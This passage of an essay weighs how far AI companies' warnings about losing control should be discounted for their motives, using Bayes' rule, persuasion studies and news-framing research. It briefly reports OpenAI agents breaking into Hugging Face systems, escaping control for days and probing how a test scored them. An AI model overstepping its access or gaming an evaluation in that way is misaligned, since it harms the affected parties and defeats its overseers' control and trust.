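An interest can also distort what honest people say. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies might mainly fund studies of their most promising drugs. But a doctor who knows only who paid for a study should still give less weight to a favourable result if a company sponsored it, because company-sponsored studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions.

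Whole fields can share a bias too. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. An AI safety non-profit that depends on donations from worried people could have this problem even though it has no product to sell.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. For a warning, it compares how likely the speaker would be to give it if the risk were serious with how likely the speaker would be to give it anyway:

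odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the risk is serious ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

A hypothetical listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. Out of 1,000 situations that look the same to her, 200 would involve a serious risk and 800 wouldn't. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it isn't | Warnings in the 200 serious cases | Warnings in the other 800 | Her estimate after a warning |
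|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn in any case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Usually follows the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 80 | 16 | about 83% |

A warning from a speaker who would warn in any case tells her nothing, so her estimate stays at 20%. A warning from the speaker who loses by warning is the most persuasive, because he rarely raises a false alarm. But he also keeps quiet in most of the serious cases, so his silence is weak reassurance. It lowers her estimate only to about 13%, whereas silence from the speaker who usually follows the evidence would lower it to about 6%. Former OpenAI staff bound by the company's old exit agreements resembled the speaker who loses by warning.

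Now suppose she had trusted a company's warning and moved from 20% to 50%, then learned that the company would have said the same thing whatever the facts. She should go back to 20%, and any good reasons she had for that estimate still stand. Many people who call the warnings marketing seem to go further and conclude that there is little to fear, but discounting a warning is not a reason to go below the original estimate.

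A warning could lower a listener's estimate of the risk only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was absent than when it was real. The article in Mint could support such a case. It argues that companies talk up AI's destructive power because they have too few profitable uses to show investors. If companies with weak technology warned most, a warning would be a sign of weak technology. Suppose the chance of a warning is 0.6 when the risk is serious and 0.9 when it isn't. A listener who started at 20% would then drop to about 14%. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern well, because it warned loudly in a year when its revenue for the first nine months was more than 13 times that of the same months of 2025.

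Most listeners won't know which kind of speaker they are hearing. If a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be the kind that would warn regardless of the evidence and the kind that usually follows it, the company's warning should still raise her estimate from 20% to about 28%, though by less than if she were sure it was the second kind.

People can disagree about the numbers to put into Bayes' rule, so it doesn't settle the argument about Amodei. David Sacks would presumably put him in the table's top row, and Scott Alexander might put him near the bottom. The sacrifices companies make, or refuse to make, are evidence about which row fits. The same applies to reassurance. If Huang would call predictions of catastrophe unscientific whether or not they were, his saying so also leaves the listener's estimate at 20%.

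### When more voices add nothing

Two independent speakers who usually follow the evidence would together raise the listener's confidence from 20% to 80%. If the second only repeats the first, she should stay at the 50% she reached after hearing the first. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is reliable, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word.

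The problem arises even when followers are less slavish than that. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if he is just as likely to share another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Such a person might agree only 40% of the time, and his agreement would still add no evidence. It does add some if he can notice the other person's mistakes, for example because he ran his own experiment or looked for holes in the argument before accepting it.

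Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed the July letter asking for regulation and a slowdown. Together, their signatures are stronger evidence than one person's testimony but weaker than that of 1,400 independent witnesses. An engineer who watched a model misbehave in her own tests adds more evidence than a colleague who read about it in the company chat.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Only an expert can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the expert was right. People can therefore check an expert's past predictions without becoming experts themselves.

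Some predictions about AI can be checked against later data. Amodei's January 2026 forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs covered at most five years, so anyone with employment figures will be able to judge it by early 2031. Jones makes a track-record argument when he recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to rid the world of spam within two years, and that Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars in ten. Musk's failed prediction is a reason to doubt his dates, but a poor reason to doubt Hubinger, who made neither prediction and works on something else.

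This method works worst for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Listeners have to rely on smaller forecasts, such as whether AI agents will get around the limits on their internet access.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves, but doubts that they can solve the problem by judging the experts' reliability instead. If that is right, many people should remain unsure about AI, including whether it is safe.

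### How listeners respond to motives

People reason roughly as the Bayes example recommends, at least in the laboratory. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the classic experiment, which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published in 1978. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description so that participants began with neutral opinions.

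Participants then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side. Some learned that he used to be connected with industry, and others that he used to be connected with environmental interests. His audience was also described either as company workers or as environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was more persuasive when he said something people would not have expected given his background or audience. When his background explained his position, participants thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the issue accurately, a problem Wood calls knowledge bias. When his audience explained it, they thought he was insincere and telling his listeners what they wanted to hear, which she calls reporting bias.

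Critics of AI companies could suspect either kind of bias. An Anthropic researcher who took the job because she feared AI and now works among people who share that fear might have a knowledge bias. An executive who changes his message for investors would have a reporting bias. Showing that a warning is sincere answers only the charge of reporting bias. The participants in 1978 apparently understood this, since they also found a sincere speaker with a knowledge bias less persuasive.

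A speaker's interests do not always have a large effect. Wood mentions a 1968 study in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also suspected that the advantage of taking an unexpected side might disappear if the speaker's position was very far from the listener's own. People may then prefer to think that something is wrong with the speaker. A voter who thinks extinction by AI is absurd might hear about Jacob Coxon's lost shares and decide that he is odd rather than right.

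Suspicion may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes opinions more after some time than it did at first. One proposed explanation was that people initially discount a message because they distrust the speaker's motives, and that the distrust later fades. If that happens with AI, someone who dismisses an executive's warning in September could worry about it in December, having forgotten who gave it.

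### What disclosing a conflict of interest does

Most of the later experiments concern science and medicine. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They gave 439 American college students scientific claims that were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have an opinion. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism, such as that the study had no comparison group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years.

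The students rated each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each kind of criticism lowered their ratings. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average drop divided by the standard deviation.

| Criticism | Average drop | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The study had a flaw in its method | 0.63 | 0.44 |
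| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.11, not clearly different from zero |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |

The differences among the four largest drops could be due to chance, so the students treated a conflict of interest about as seriously as a flawed study. That is hard to justify, because a study with no comparison group can't show that the powder prevents cancer, while a paid consultant might have run an excellent study. But the students had no other information to judge by, and people who already know something about AI may give less weight to who is speaking.

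Doctors' reactions vary more. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians a description of an invented antidepressant trial. Those who read that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated the trial about 31% less credible and were less likely to recommend the drug. But a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found almost no difference in average credibility between summaries that disclosed industry funding (4.64) and those that didn't (4.76). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect.

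The strength of the conflict may partly explain this. Lacasse and Leo described several conflicts, while the psychiatrists saw only a funding disclosure. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* cites research in which larger financial conflicts reduced trust more.

By the logic of the Bayes example, a company-funded trial that finds a drug doesn't work deserves extra credit, since the company would have preferred the opposite result. The Dutch psychiatrists didn't seem to give such trials that extra credit. They found trials with negative results more credible than trials with positive ones (5.10 against 4.29), but the gap was no bigger when a company had paid for the trial.

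Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. According to *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, disclosure may make some readers trust the material more and others dismiss it, and researchers may exaggerate because they expect readers to doubt them. When Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be wary of her because an AI company pays her, some of them may have trusted her more for saying so.

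These studies apply only partly to AI. A drug company clearly wants its drug to work, but people disagree about whether Anthropic gains or loses when Amodei says that AI could escape control. Reminding people that he runs an AI company could therefore make some doubt his warning and others take it more seriously.

### Three ways to displace evidence

Talk about motives could crowd out evidence about loss of control in three ways:

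- **Lost space:** an article spends its paragraphs on share sales and has none left for what the agents did.
- **Lost learning:** readers finish the article knowing less about the risk than they would have learned from a different one.
- **Stopped inquiry:** a reader or reporter finds a motive, takes the question as settled and looks no further.

A long article might cover both financial motives and the evidence, but a reader could still stop considering the evidence at the first mention of a share sale.

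Research on persuasion makes the last of them plausible. Chaiken (1980) contrasts people who work through a message's arguments with people who rely on easier cues, such as who the speaker is. Wood, following Chaiken's work, expected people to rely on the easier cues when a subject doesn't involve them much and their opinion has no foreseeable consequences. That could describe a voter who worries about AI but ranks it far below rent. Such a voter can think "they're only saying it to sell shares" in far less time than it takes to read an incident report.

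### What research on election news suggests

Strategy coverage is news that explains people's claims by what they stand to gain, instead of examining whether the claims are true. Researchers have studied it mainly in politics, where a story about a health plan can become a story about which voters the plan is meant to win. In *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism*, Cappella and Jamieson (1996) drew on four years of their own studies and concluded that even subtle changes in a story's framing can trigger cynicism when the frame stresses strategy or conflict.

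Alon Zoizner's meta-analysis, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), combined 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. Strategy coverage increased political cynicism (d = 0.32) and reduced knowledge of the substance of politics (d = −0.31). If knowledge follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 38th. People also thought less of the news items (d = −0.22), but there was no evidence that they took less part in politics.

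The most relevant finding is the loss of knowledge, which is modest but not trivial. Part of the loss may occur because stories about campaign tactics leave less room for policy. If so, a reporter could avoid that part of the loss by covering the Hugging Face break-in in full and adding a paragraph about OpenAI's finances.

Elections also differ from AI risk in that voters are choosing a person, so a candidate's tactics are part of what they are judging. Nobody votes on whether an AI system will resist shutdown, so a story about Altman's tactics may leave out even more of the question than a story about a candidate's tactics does. However, cynicism about AI executives has less room to grow, since 45% of Americans already told Quinnipiac that they had no trust in them.

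The two experiments in *Media in the game of politics* (2008) are closer to the AI debate because they used news about government and policy, not campaigns. Strategy stories still made people more cynical than stories about the issues did. Stories about politicians' publicity efforts had a stronger effect on people who knew more about politics. If that holds for AI, a story that presents a warning as public relations could make even well-informed readers more cynical. However, other research found more cynicism only among less knowledgeable people.

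Strategy coverage may also do some good. *Strategy News Is Good News* (Zoizner, Shenhav and colleagues, 2021) found that such coverage reduced people's hostility towards the opposing party.

There is little direct evidence on this question for AI. The content studies of AI news didn't count how often reporters attributed a warning to the speaker's motives. Kestin and Soares found that when a Harvard audience heard arguments about extinction, people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them, but they didn't test the effect of accusations about motives. A researcher could do so by giving everyone the same summary of the July break-ins, adding a paragraph about share sales for half of them, and checking what each group remembered and whether they wanted to read more.

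### What six commentaries did with the evidence

Six commentaries from 2026 illustrate how differently writers combine motives with evidence, but they aren't a sample, so they can't show how common any approach is.

The article in Mint comes closest to considering only motive. It mentions that one internal and two independent groups investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but instead of reporting what they found, it treats the story as an example of saying one thing and meaning another. The outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how a test was scoring them, which would have supported the author's complaint that newspapers published the agents' messages to make them look sinister. Near the end, the article says that AI agents may soon be able to do unprecedented harm, and then returns to the companies' skill at manipulation.

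Jones does ask for evidence, writing that Coxon offered none and that there is none for recursive self-improvement. But he doesn't discuss the July break-ins or consult outside experts on the risk. He also says "none of that has come to pass" about past alarms, including those about loss of control. When he wrote this in October 2026, OpenAI had already lost control of some of its agents for days. He could have argued that this was too minor to count.

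Parmy Olson's Straits Times column shows that a writer can both question motives and check claims. She compares executives' predictions about jobs with outside research, including a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. The survey doesn't refute a forecast about the next five years, but it is the right kind of evidence to look for. She calls Anthropic's evidence about its Mythos model unsettling and says it is hard to tell how far the warnings are scaremongering "with no insight into the model itself".

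Serazio supports his argument with television commercials, which are evidence about how companies sell AI. They aren't evidence about whether people can control it, and he doesn't claim they are. Marx's essay was one of a pair. The news site Zeteo had published Nate Soares's case for taking the threat seriously the day before, so subscribers could read about both the danger and the industry. Editors can easily pair essays this way to keep either argument from displacing the other.

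Alexander, who defends the warnings, cites outside experts the most, including the survey of 1,580 researchers, Hinton and Bengio. Yet much of his essay is about what Amodei and other leaders said years ago. That is a sensible answer to an accusation of bad faith, but it is still about motives. If critics allege a plot and defenders spend their essays disproving it, readers can follow the exchange without learning how an AI system might get out of control or what could stop it.

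### Why critics say motives are part of the evidence

Critics can reply that they must ask about motives because the companies hold so much of the evidence. Olson could not examine Mythos. Jones complains that companies keep their training data secret and do not, or cannot, explain how their systems work. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's invitation. When a company decides which incidents to disclose and who may see the records, asking what it gains from those decisions is part of checking the evidence. Goldman makes a similar point about laypeople, for whom an expert's interests are often among the easiest relevant facts to find out.

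This is a good reply to claims that rest on a company's word. It is weaker for the break-in itself, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and Hugging Face's account doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty. It is weaker still for arguments that anyone can examine, and for the worries of people who have never worked for an AI company.

Critics also say that alarm about losing control of AI can displace scrutiny of the companies building it. Marx thinks the companies themselves pose the greater threat. If legislators spend a hearing asking Altman how superintelligence might behave, they treat him as an expert witness and may never ask why a few executives get to decide how fast to build it. The experiments on extinction headlines don't settle this, because they measured concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, not scrutiny of who holds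 power. But warnings about losing control can also prompt that scrutiny. Coxon objected to private companies making decisions about superintelligence alone, and Altman himself named the concentration of power as one of two ways AI could go very badly.

Suspicion about motives is most useful when it leads people to ask for something specific, such as test results, incident logs or access for outsiders. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would let the public rely less on Anthropic's word, but people would still have reason to ask who chooses and pays the evaluators.
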